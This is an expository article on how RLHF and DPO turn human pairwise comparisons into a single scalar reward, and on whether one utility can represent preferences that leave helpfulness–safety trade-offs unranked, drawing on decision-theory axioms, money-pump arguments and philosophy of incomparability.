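# Learning one utility from human comparisons when objectives conflict

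## How comparisons between two answers become a single score

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from people's judgements, so nobody has to write the goal as a formula. Usually, a person compares two outputs, such as two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. An algorithm then searches for a *scalar utility*, which gives each answer a single number so that the preferred answer in each pair has the higher one. Further training makes the system more likely to produce answers with high numbers. For large language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a central role in landmark models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

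The procedure assumes that people can rank the two answers. They often can, but when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, a careful judge may decline to put either first. A single score cannot represent that refusal. How developers collect the labels and fit the score to them determines what it represents instead.

### Collecting the comparisons

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing between two answers is much easier than writing the one correct answer with the right tone or degree of caution. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was an easy choice because the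 other answer was out of date.

Few developers publish how they gather such data, but the chip company NVIDIA has done so in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of 40,476 comparisons. The researchers took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five annotators, from a pool of more than 6,400, then judged each pair independently. Each annotator chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and had to justify the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators could flag a pair if neither answer was valid, but they had no grade for "equally good". The team dropped every flagged pair. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements that agreed best, dropped the pair if even those lay far apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to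 a whole number. Some pairs scored zero because some annotators slightly favoured one answer and others slightly favoured the other. The team released these pairs but did not train its reward models on them.

Other projects use other scales. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must favor one answer. He adds that almost everyone ends up reducing each judgement to one chosen and one rejected answer, whatever the scale.

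The same person may also judge the same pair differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, but such inconsistency is one reason statisticians treat a label as the outcome of a chance process rather than a fixed fact about the pair.

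### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward learner therefore needs a rule that links scores to probabilities. The predominant one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the score of answer y. The *margin* of a pair is the difference between its two scores, and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is the logistic function σ of the margin:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

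If the margin is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368 and 1/1.368 is about 0.731, so the model predicts that y₁ wins roughly 73 judgements in 100. A margin of zero gives an even chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

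The scores come from a *reward model*. This is usually a pretrained language model in which developers have replaced the final layer with one that outputs a single number. Wang and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and computed the number from the model's internal state at the end of the answer. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for one comparison is

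loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*OR Else* (2026), a paper on training language models, states that this loss function equals log 2, about 0.693, when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. When one answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.313 if the annotator chose that answer and 1.313 if they chose the other. If people choose y₁ in 73.1% of a large number of judgements, the average loss is lowest when y₁ leads by 1, the logarithm of the odds 0.731/0.269. If they always choose y₁, the loss keeps falling as y₁'s lead grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

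The predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Liu and colleagues observe that when the features the language model extracts from an answer stay fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

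The Bradley–Terry model is also an assumption about how people choose, and data can violate it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that preference data fit the model exactly when each answer has a positive strength and the odds in every pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. Odds must then multiply along a chain, so if people choose y₁ over y₂ at 3 to 1, and y₂ over y₃ at 2 to 1, they must choose y₁ over y₃ at 6 to 1. When the data lack this structure, training still aims at a set of scores, those of the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed preferences in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Pairs that occur more often get more weight.

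The two probabilities in a pair always add up to one, so the model cannot represent a judge who picks neither answer. Some extensions of the model add a tie as a third outcome. Even these assume that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, an assumption decision theorists call completeness.

### What further training does with the scores

The reward model is only a means. Developers next train the language model itself to produce answers with high scores, and they add a penalty for straying from a *reference model*, usually the same language model before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a brake the language model may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The quantity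 to maximise is

average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π(y) for the same probability in the ideal trained model. Then π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Dividing the expression for y₁ by the one for y₂ removes the constant of proportionality and leaves the margin in the exponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, e raised to the margin is just the odds that a person prefers y₁, so with p for that preference probability

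π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) states that the odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the preference odds.

The exponent can be large. In experiments on translation and summarisation, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used values of β that included 0.7 and 0.1. For the earlier margin of 1, where the preference odds are about 2.7 to 1, the ideal model multiplies the reference odds by about 4 at β = 0.7 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A modest lead in the score, whatever its source, can thus almost completely determine which of the two answers users see. The factor is 1 at p = ½, which leaves the reference odds unchanged, and infinite at p = 1. Chen, Malladi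 and colleagues warn against reading a single annotator's choice as p = 1, since one vote is a poor estimate of a proportion, but they note that most datasets come from a single rater or contain only the aggregated verdict.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for π(y) for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer is β times the difference between their log-ratios. With this margin in the Bradley–Terry loss, one can train the language model directly on the comparisons, and the language model also serves as the reward model. DPO avoids the reinforcement learning step, but it keeps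 the Bradley–Terry assumption and so still gives each answer a single score.

The odds formula describes the ideal optimum that the training objective pulls towards, but it is a poor predictor of where a given model ends up, because actual training falls well short of that optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that most preference-trained models gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, the figure on one dataset was 54% after correcting for answer length, whereas perfect optimisation would have reached 98% at a middling value of β.

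### A protocol with four possible answers

Researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons before 2017, mostly in small or simple settings. Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep neural networks, and much later work builds on their protocol. They trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and typically responded within three to five seconds. They could answer that the first clip was better, that the second was better, that the two were equally good, or that they were unable to compare them.

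The database stored each judgement as a pair of weights that sum to one. A preference put all the weight on one clip. "Equally good" became a half-and-half label, with weight ½ on each. The loss for a comparison was the weighted sum

−w₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) − w₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)

and with weights of ½ it is smallest when the two clips have the same total score. The team also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, since people make some mistakes however large the margin is.

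The database excluded pairs that a contractor was unable to compare, so these pairs contributed nothing to the loss. The fitting therefore treated a pair that someone had declined to rank the same as a pair nobody had seen. This may have mattered little for clips of a second or two, but it matters more if people decline because the two options are good in different ways.

### Objectives, dominance and conflicting pairs

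An *objective* is one respect in which people judge options, such as helpfulness or safety. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In a *conflicting pair*, each option is better on some objective, so neither dominates. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car that must trade speed against safety. They regard an expert's "not deciding" in such a case as a signal rather than a failure, because it shows where the objectives conflict.

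Conflicting pairs are common in some widely used data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted the pairs in which one answer is labeled better on one objective and the other answer is labeled better on another. These made up 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, they made up 11.86% with three objectives and 17.94% with five. The share depends heavily on a dataset's questions and on how many objectives its makers label.

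A judge may still be able to rank two answers when objectives conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a request for a US senator's home address. The answer that supplied an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while the refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13. Each objective favors a different answer, but many people would choose the refusal without hesitation. The counts by Li and colleagues are therefore an upper limit on how often conflict on those objectives leaves a judge unable to rank the answers, and the true number could be far lower.

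In an invented example of the harder case, someone asks a chatbot how to stop taking a sleeping pill. Answer A gives a full schedule for reducing the dose but barely mentions the dangers. Answer A⁺ gives the same schedule in a clearer layout. Answer B explains the dangers of withdrawal and urges the person to see a doctor, but gives little of a schedule. Their scores are as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
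|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A⁺ | 3.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

A⁺ dominates A because it is more helpful and equally safe. B conflicts with both because it is safer but less helpful. The judge in the example prefers A⁺ to A but does not rank B against either. On the annotation form, judges record which answer is better, not the numbers in the table, so this judge has nothing to enter when comparing B with A or A⁺.

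Developers usually handle such a pair in one of three ways. They can force a choice, for example with an eight-point scale that has no midpoint, and record the judge's pick as the preferred answer. They can record a tie, in which case the half-and-half label makes training pull the two scores together. Or they can discard the pair, as Christiano and colleagues did, and fit the score to the remaining comparisons.

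## What must hold for one utility to describe a person's preferences

The judge in the sleeping-pill example prefers A⁺ to A but doesn't rank B against either. Two options are *incomparable* for a person who neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one number per option can represent a person's preferences, including preferences about risk, exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. The judge's preferences violate the first axiom, completeness, which requires that no two options be incomparable.

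### The four axioms

The theorem is about *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
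- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third lottery into both X and Y does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with two coins that have the same chance of heads and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the coin that gives an apple on heads to the one that gives a banana. Continuity rules out absolute priorities. A judge who would not accept even the slightest risk to safety for any gain in helpfulness violates continuity, even though their ranking is complete.

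When all four axioms hold, there is a utility u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The usual way to measure u shows what each axiom contributes. We give the best answer a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then offer the judge a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields the best answer with probability p and the worst otherwise, and raise p until she is indifferent. That p is the utility of B. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. Transitivity ensures that the utilities of two answers match the judge's ranking of them, even though each was measured separately. Independence makes the utility of a lottery the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. Completeness guarantees that the judge can always compare the two options.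 Without it, she might prefer B for certain when p is below 0.4, prefer the lottery when p is above 0.7, and be unable to rank them in between, so B would have a range of utilities instead of one.

When a person ranks a short list of answers and no lotteries are involved, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility to exist, because the answers can be numbered in order from the bottom up. Independence and continuity give meaning to the distances between the numbers. RLHF depends on those distances, but annotators compare single answers rather than lotteries, so their labels cannot show whether their preferences satisfy independence or continuity.

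### Why one number implies completeness

For any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. So if a scalar utility represents someone's preferences, that person must either prefer the option with the higher utility or, if the utilities are equal, be indifferent.

Suppose A has a utility of 0 and A⁺ a utility of 1. If B's utility is higher than A's, it implies that the judge prefers B to A. If B's utility is equal to A's or lower, it implies that she prefers A⁺ to B. She has neither preference, so no utility for B describes her correctly.

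Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. If A and B were equally good, any improvement to A would make it better than B, so a judge who still has no preference after the improvement was not indifferent before it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the person's preferences are complete. The example makes this plausible, because a judge who insisted that B was tied with both A and A⁺ would have to explain how two answers can equal B when one is better than the other. Calling both pairs incomparable avoids this problem.

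Drago and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves disputed the completeness axiom, questioning whether a person can always decide between two alternatives. The mathematician Robert Aumann later called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He thought the others also describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal.

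### A set of utilities in place of one

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume that a person can compare every pair of options. If the person prefers X to Y, then X has the higher utility, but a higher utility does not imply a preference. For the judge, A⁺ must have a higher number than A, and B can have any number. Such a utility never contradicts her preferences, but someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell which differences reflect a preference. Aumann's 1964 correction withdrew one of the paper's other theorems as stated and showed that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

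Giving each option several numbers can preserve the distinction that a single number loses. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) credit the economist Efe Ok with proving in 2002 that a *vector utility*, which assigns each option a list of numbers, can represent incomplete preferences. One option is at least as good as another exactly when none of its numbers is lower than the other's corresponding number. Two options are incomparable when each has the higher number in at least one position.

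Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), extended the idea to lotteries. They kept the other standard axioms and dropped completeness. When the possible prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list of prizes satisfies, there is a set U of ordinary utilities such that

X is at least as good as Y exactly when the average of u under X is at least the average of u under Y, for every u in U

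The person has a preference between two options only when every utility in U ranks them the same way. If U contains a single utility, this reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

The simplest set of utilities for the judge contains two, the helpfulness and safety scores in the earlier table. A⁺ scores higher than A on helpfulness and no lower on safety. B scores lower than both on helpfulness but higher than both on safety. The set therefore reproduces her one preference, A⁺ over A, and leaves B unranked against either.

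The utilities can be the objectives themselves or different ways of weighing them. Suppose an answer's value is its helpfulness plus w times its safety, and the judge considers every w from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. A⁺ beats A by 0.5 for every w. B beats A only if w is above 1, and beats A⁺ only if w is above 1.25, so she can't rank B against either. A judge who accepts only weights from 1.5 to 2 prefers B to both.

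This explains how a conflicting pair can still be an easy choice. In the earlier request for a US senator's home address, the refusal loses 10.09 points of helpfulness and gains 45.38 points of harmlessness. The refusal is better at any weight on harmlessness above about 0.22, and few people would accept a lower weight. Whether two options are incomparable therefore depends on the options and on how much disagreement about the weights a person tolerates.

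Representing incomplete preferences can be computationally hard. Drago, Mussi and Metelli show that the smallest number of utilities that can represent a set of preferences equals its *order dimension*, which is the smallest number of complete rankings whose shared comparisons are exactly those preferences. The judge's preferences have order dimension two. From best to worst, one ranking could be B, A⁺, A and the other A⁺, A, B, so the only comparison they share is A⁺ above A. The order dimension never exceeds the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable options, but finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Learning the utilities from labels is a further problem.

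### The case for completeness

The simplest argument for completeness is that people have to choose anyway. A chatbot must send the user something, and a judge with two contracts will sign one. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, repeated choices reveal it fully. Someone who always takes X prefers X, and someone who takes X on some days and Y on others is indifferent between them.

Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if a person satisfies all the axioms, we can relabel each of her ties as a case of incomparability. Her behavior need not change, and she becomes no easier to exploit. Telling the two apart therefore requires a practical test, and Gustafsson uses the one from the small-improvement argument. Any small improvement or loss to one of the options breaks a tie, but incomparability persists through at least some of them.

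That mark also makes possible a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves a person paying for something she could have kept for free. Suppose the judge holds A⁺ and knows which swaps are coming.

1. Someone offers her B for A⁺. She does not prefer A⁺ to B, so accepting goes against no preference.
2. The same person offers her A for B. She does not prefer B to A, so again she may accept.

Her swaps have taken her from A⁺ to A, the same schedule in a less clear layout. A person with a single utility could not end up there, because each swap she accepted would have to leave her utility the same or higher.

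The argument is weak because the judge may accept each swap, but nothing compels her to. If she stops after the first, the trader has only exchanged B for A⁺. Gustafsson accepts that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. He also argues that a rational person would refuse the first swap, because it could lead to something worse than A⁺ and could not lead to anything she prefers to it.

He then turns that caution against her. The new scheme needs two more answers: A⁻, slightly worse than A, and B⁻, slightly worse than B. All the A versions remain incomparable with both B versions. The judge holds A⁺ and receives up to four offers, and the first swap she accepts ends the trading. She can swap A⁺ for A, then for A⁻, then for B, then for B⁻. To decide, she reasons backwards from the last offer:

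- At the fourth offer she could keep A⁺ or take B⁻, since she ranks neither above the other.
- At the third, refusing B might leave her with B⁻, which is worse than B, and cannot leave her with anything she prefers to B. Caution tells her to take B.
- At the second, the real choice is therefore between A⁻ and B, and she might take either.
- At the first, refusing A might leave her with A⁻, which is worse than A, and cannot leave her with anything she prefers to A. Caution tells her to take A.

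So this time her preferences and her caution together require her to swap A⁺ for A straight away, although she could have kept A⁺ by refusing all four offers.

The argument has several premises besides caution. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Another, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that only the options still within reach matter to a choice, so what the judge gave up earlier should not affect it. He also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an irrational act in even one possible situation. So it does not matter that nobody is likely to meet such a trader, and he does not try to show that incomplete preferences usually do harm.

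### Replies to the money pump

People can choose between options without ranking them. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1997 for *maximality*, the rule that a person may choose any option if they prefer no other available option to it. When offered all three answers, the judge may therefore choose A⁺ or B, but not A. If she required an answer at least as good as every other, she could not choose, because there is no such answer. Under maximality, a choice need not express a preference or a tie. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) answers the argument that an agent "has to choose something" by making the same point, that an agent can pick arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them.

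Maximality makes choices less informative. If the judge picks A⁺ over B, an observer learns only that she does not prefer B. Maximality also fails to stop the simple pump, because it applies only to the options currently available and so permits both swaps.

Thornley's agent also remembers the options it has turned down, and it never chooses an option that it likes less than one of them. If the judge follows this policy and has given up A⁺ for B, she refuses A and keeps B. In the four-offer scheme, she will not take B⁻ after refusing B, or A⁻ after refusing A. She ends up with A⁺ or B, so she no longer has a reason to be cautious.

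Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has given up A⁺, and the policy now rules out X because X is worse than A⁺. If the only other option, Y, is worse than X, then by transitivity Y is also worse than A⁺. But the agent would have known that both options were worse than A⁺, so it would not have given A⁺ up.

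The policy violates Decision-Tree Separability. Two people with the same preferences can face the same choice between B and A but be permitted different options, because one of them once held A⁺. Gustafsson finds this hard to justify, since A⁺ is now out of reach for both and it is unclear why it should matter to only one of them. He grants that a binding rule of this kind would block his argument, but he holds that such plans have problems of their own. A related worry, only partly right, is that an agent with such a memory gradually comes to act as if its preferences were complete, since each refusal limits what it may do next. After giving up A⁺, the judge must refuse A, but she may still swap B for something better than A⁺, and in a new problem her preferences are no more complete than before.

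The dispute matters less for reward learning than its prominence suggests. If Gustafsson is right, the judge ought to have a ranking, but she may still not have one, and an algorithm that learns from her labels has to describe the preferences she has. Completeness also matters more than the other axioms because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson assumes it in arguing for transitivity, independence and continuity.

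### What carries over to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and receives a number, the reward, after each. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries of histories.

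The four axioms give each complete history a utility. To split that utility into rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Putting the same first step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, whatever the two histories are. With h for the rest of the history, they prove that the five axioms hold exactly when

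u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for some reward r that depends only on the step itself. A reward model that scores a whole answer at once does not need the fifth axiom, but it still needs completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the consequence that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that leave no room for incomparability.

Bowling and colleagues reply to the objection that people are irrational by separating a person's goal from how they pursue it. A person can choose erratically and still have a goal that satisfies every axiom. This answers the objection that choices are noisy, but it does not help with the judge, because the gap is in the judge's goal itself.

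Even people who rank everything can have goals that no scalar reward expresses. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while its average safety stays at 2 or more. Response A has a helpfulness of 3 and a safety of 1, and response B has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 3. The developer prefers B to A because only B meets the safety requirement. But giving each response half the time also meets it, with an average safety of 2, and raises average helpfulness from 1 to 2, so the developer prefers this mixture to always giving B. This violates independence, which implies that if B is better than A, replacing half of the Bs with As makes things worse. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

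Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rules that rank every policy by its expected total reward on each of several objectives. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions; for a chatbot, it amounts to a probability for each answer. They prove that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the objectives' separate rewards does. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can therefore reproduce a rule that gives one objective absolute priority, counts how many objectives reach a threshold, maximises one objective subject to a minimum on another, or maximises whichever objective is doing worst.

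The three answers show why the last of these fails. A and B each have a worst average of 1 alone, but the half-and-half mixture has a worst average of 2. Under any single score, the mixture's average is midway between the scores of A and B, so it cannot exceed both.

The result assumes a complete ranking of policies, so this limit and incomparability can each occur without the other. It also concerns the order of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that if the aim is only to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training rarely finds the best one, so the order of imperfect policies also matters.

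Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply these limits to aligning AI with human values. They argue that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences, because people hold values that they cannot always trade against one another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete. They propose a three-stage model of decisions in which a person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides, perhaps with some pairs of options still unranked. A scalar utility assumes that the second stage leaves no pair unranked.

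They still see a use for numerical utilities. A full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation, whereas a utility is compact and applies to options nobody has compared. They suggest alternatives that keep some of that compactness, such as vector utilities and utilities that give each option a range. They see a place for scalar reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against each other.

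## Incomparable, equally good, hard to judge, or disputed

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B from the sleeping-pill example, and 50 choose each. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split by giving the two answers the same score. At least four situations could produce it:

- Incomparability: the annotators prefer neither answer and do not consider them equally good, so they pick arbitrarily.
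- Indifference: the annotators consider the answers equally good, and again pick arbitrarily.
- An undetected difference: one answer is better by the annotators' own standards, but they do not notice why.
- Disagreement: half of the annotators firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B.

Equal scores are correct only if the annotators are indifferent between the two answers. If the answers are incomparable, no pair of scores is correct. If the annotators missed a flaw in one answer, more time or a fact-check would help. If they disagree with each other, they will still disagree after a more careful review, and the developer has to decide whose preference to follow.

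*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) argues that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what someone chooses. This contradicts an assumption economists have often made, that the preferences revealed by a person's choices must be complete, which would make incomparability impossible to detect from choices. For example, the sleeping-pill judge would take either A or B if offered only those two. If they were equally good, she would treat them alike in any larger set too. But when A⁺ is also on offer, she would take A⁺ or B and never A. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition which implies that if she is willing to take A when B is available, she should never accept B and refuse A when both are on offer. To apply this reasoning, the observer must know every option she is willing to take, whereas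 an annotation form usually records only one.

### Conflict, missing information and disagreement

A judge may be unable to rank two options because she knows too little about them or because they are good in different ways. In *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke name ignorance and conflict as the two main sources of incomparability and propose a logic that distinguishes them. The logic counts evidence for and against the statement "X is at least as good as Y" separately, so the statement can be true, false, unknown, or both true and false.

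Tsoukiàs and Vincke illustrate this with five examiners who assess five candidates and may leave pairs unranked. The claim that one candidate is at least as good as another has enough support if three examiners agree with it, and serious opposition if two strictly prefer the other candidate. A conventional rule accepts the claim only if it has enough support and no serious opposition. Eight of the ten pairs are incomparable under that rule, but for different reasons. In one pair, at most one examiner prefers either candidate and at least two do not rank them, which they call ignorance. In another, two examiners prefer one candidate, two prefer the other, and the fifth does not rank them, which they call a strong conflict.

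Drago and colleagues adopt the distinction and design their learning method only for conflict. They group missing data with ambiguous questions and irrational judges, and note that practical methods do not separate these cases from conflict.

A group can also be divided over a pair when its members are not torn individually. Four of the five examiners had a clear preference in the disputed pair. Asking each person the same question again can reveal this kind of disagreement. If 50 annotators always choose A and 50 always choose B, everyone repeats their first answer. If all 100 pick at random, only about half do. One label per person can't distinguish these cases, because both give a roughly even split.

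### The small-improvement test

The small-improvement argument from the previous section can also be used to test whether a judge who prefers neither A nor B considers them equally good. The experimenter improves A slightly, checks that the judge prefers the new version, A⁺, to A, and asks her to compare A⁺ with B. A judge who considered A and B equally good would now choose A⁺, so one who still has no preference did not consider them equally good.

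In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Wang (2025) applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying home to care for his mother. Being able to contribute slightly more to the war would not have settled his choice, so the two options were not equally good.

The test only works on one person's judgements. Suppose half of the annotators firmly prefer B even to A⁺, and the other half firmly prefer A to B. Everyone prefers A⁺ to A, yet A and A⁺ each win half of their comparisons with B. The pooled labels therefore look like those of incomparable options, although every annotator has a complete ranking.

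A single person's answers may have another explanation. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced *semiorders*, which describe someone who has a utility for each option but notices only differences above some threshold. If the threshold is 1 and A is worth 0, B 0.8 and A⁺ 1.6, the judge notices that A⁺ is better than A but notices no difference between B and either of them. Her answers pass the test for incomparability even though one utility ranks all three.

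Larger improvements can distinguish the two accounts. B can seem level with both A and A⁺ only if its utility is within 1 of each, so A⁺ can exceed A by at most 2. If A⁺ is better by 2.5, the judge must notice either that B beats A or that A⁺ beats B.

The judge in the earlier example well exceeds that limit. She values an answer at its helpfulness plus w times its safety and accepts any w from 0.5 to 2. B has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 3, so she leaves it unranked against every version of A with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness between 2 and 5, a range of 3 points. But she notices the half-point improvement from A to A⁺, so her threshold must be below 0.5, and a semiorder would leave B unranked over a range of less than 1 point.

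An experimenter can run a similar check without measuring any utilities. If a judge notices both the step from A to A⁺ and the step from A⁺ to a still better A⁺⁺, the two steps together exceed twice her threshold, so she cannot find B level with all three. The money-pump scheme with four offers has this forbidden pattern, because B is incomparable there with three successively better versions of A.

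These checks assume the same threshold for every pair. People may well find it easier to compare two drafts of one schedule than to compare a schedule with a warning. In the example, suppose B is worth as much as a version of A with a helpfulness of 3.5, and the judge notices differences above 0.4 between similar answers but only above 1.5 between dissimilar ones. She would make the same judgments as the judge with a range of weights. Larger improvements therefore rule out a fixed threshold, but not a hidden ranking whose differences are harder to notice in some pairs than in others.

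### Whether a hidden ranking exists

Philosophers disagree about whether a ranking exists in such cases, even for a judge who knows every relevant fact. Joseph Raz held that no comparison applies, so neither option is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang argues that they may instead be *on a par*, a fourth way for two options to compare besides better, worse and equally good.

In her main argument, Chang starts with a terrible version of B that is clearly worse than A and improves it in small steps until it becomes B. One tiny improvement in one respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so A and B must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, some fourth relation, which Chang calls parity, must hold between them. Luke Elson objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into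 something else, but removing enough grains does. He thinks that apparent parity comes from the vagueness of "better".

A reward model's single score can represent neither parity nor incomparability. Parity may matter more for deciding when to collect the label. Wang agrees with Chang that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. An annotator who thinks for ten minutes may then report a real preference that they did not have when they first saw the pair.

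John Broome and others hold that it is vague which of the ordinary comparisons applies, much as it is vague exactly how many grains make a heap. Some reasonable ways of making "better" precise rank A first, and others rank B first. In a related model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Wang adopts, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. On these views, a forced label reflects whichever weighting the annotator used. A 70–30 split may then show how common each weighting is, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model would wrongly turn it into a difference in quality.

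A minority of philosophers believe that a true ranking always exists but that people sometimes cannot know it. If so, completeness holds, and a forced choice is a fallible but reasonable report of that ranking. But it is hard to say what the judge doesn't know. Sartre's student could learn exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, and the choice would still seem hard. According to Wang, most philosophers in the field conclude that the difficulty lies in the values themselves.

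### Differences that annotators miss

In practice, annotators often do lack information. Someone who compares two long answers in a minute may not notice that one recommends a dangerous dose. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with one extra factor. Let Δ be the amount by which the second answer is better once the annotator has considered everything relevant. Then

log odds of choosing the second answer = η + β × Δ

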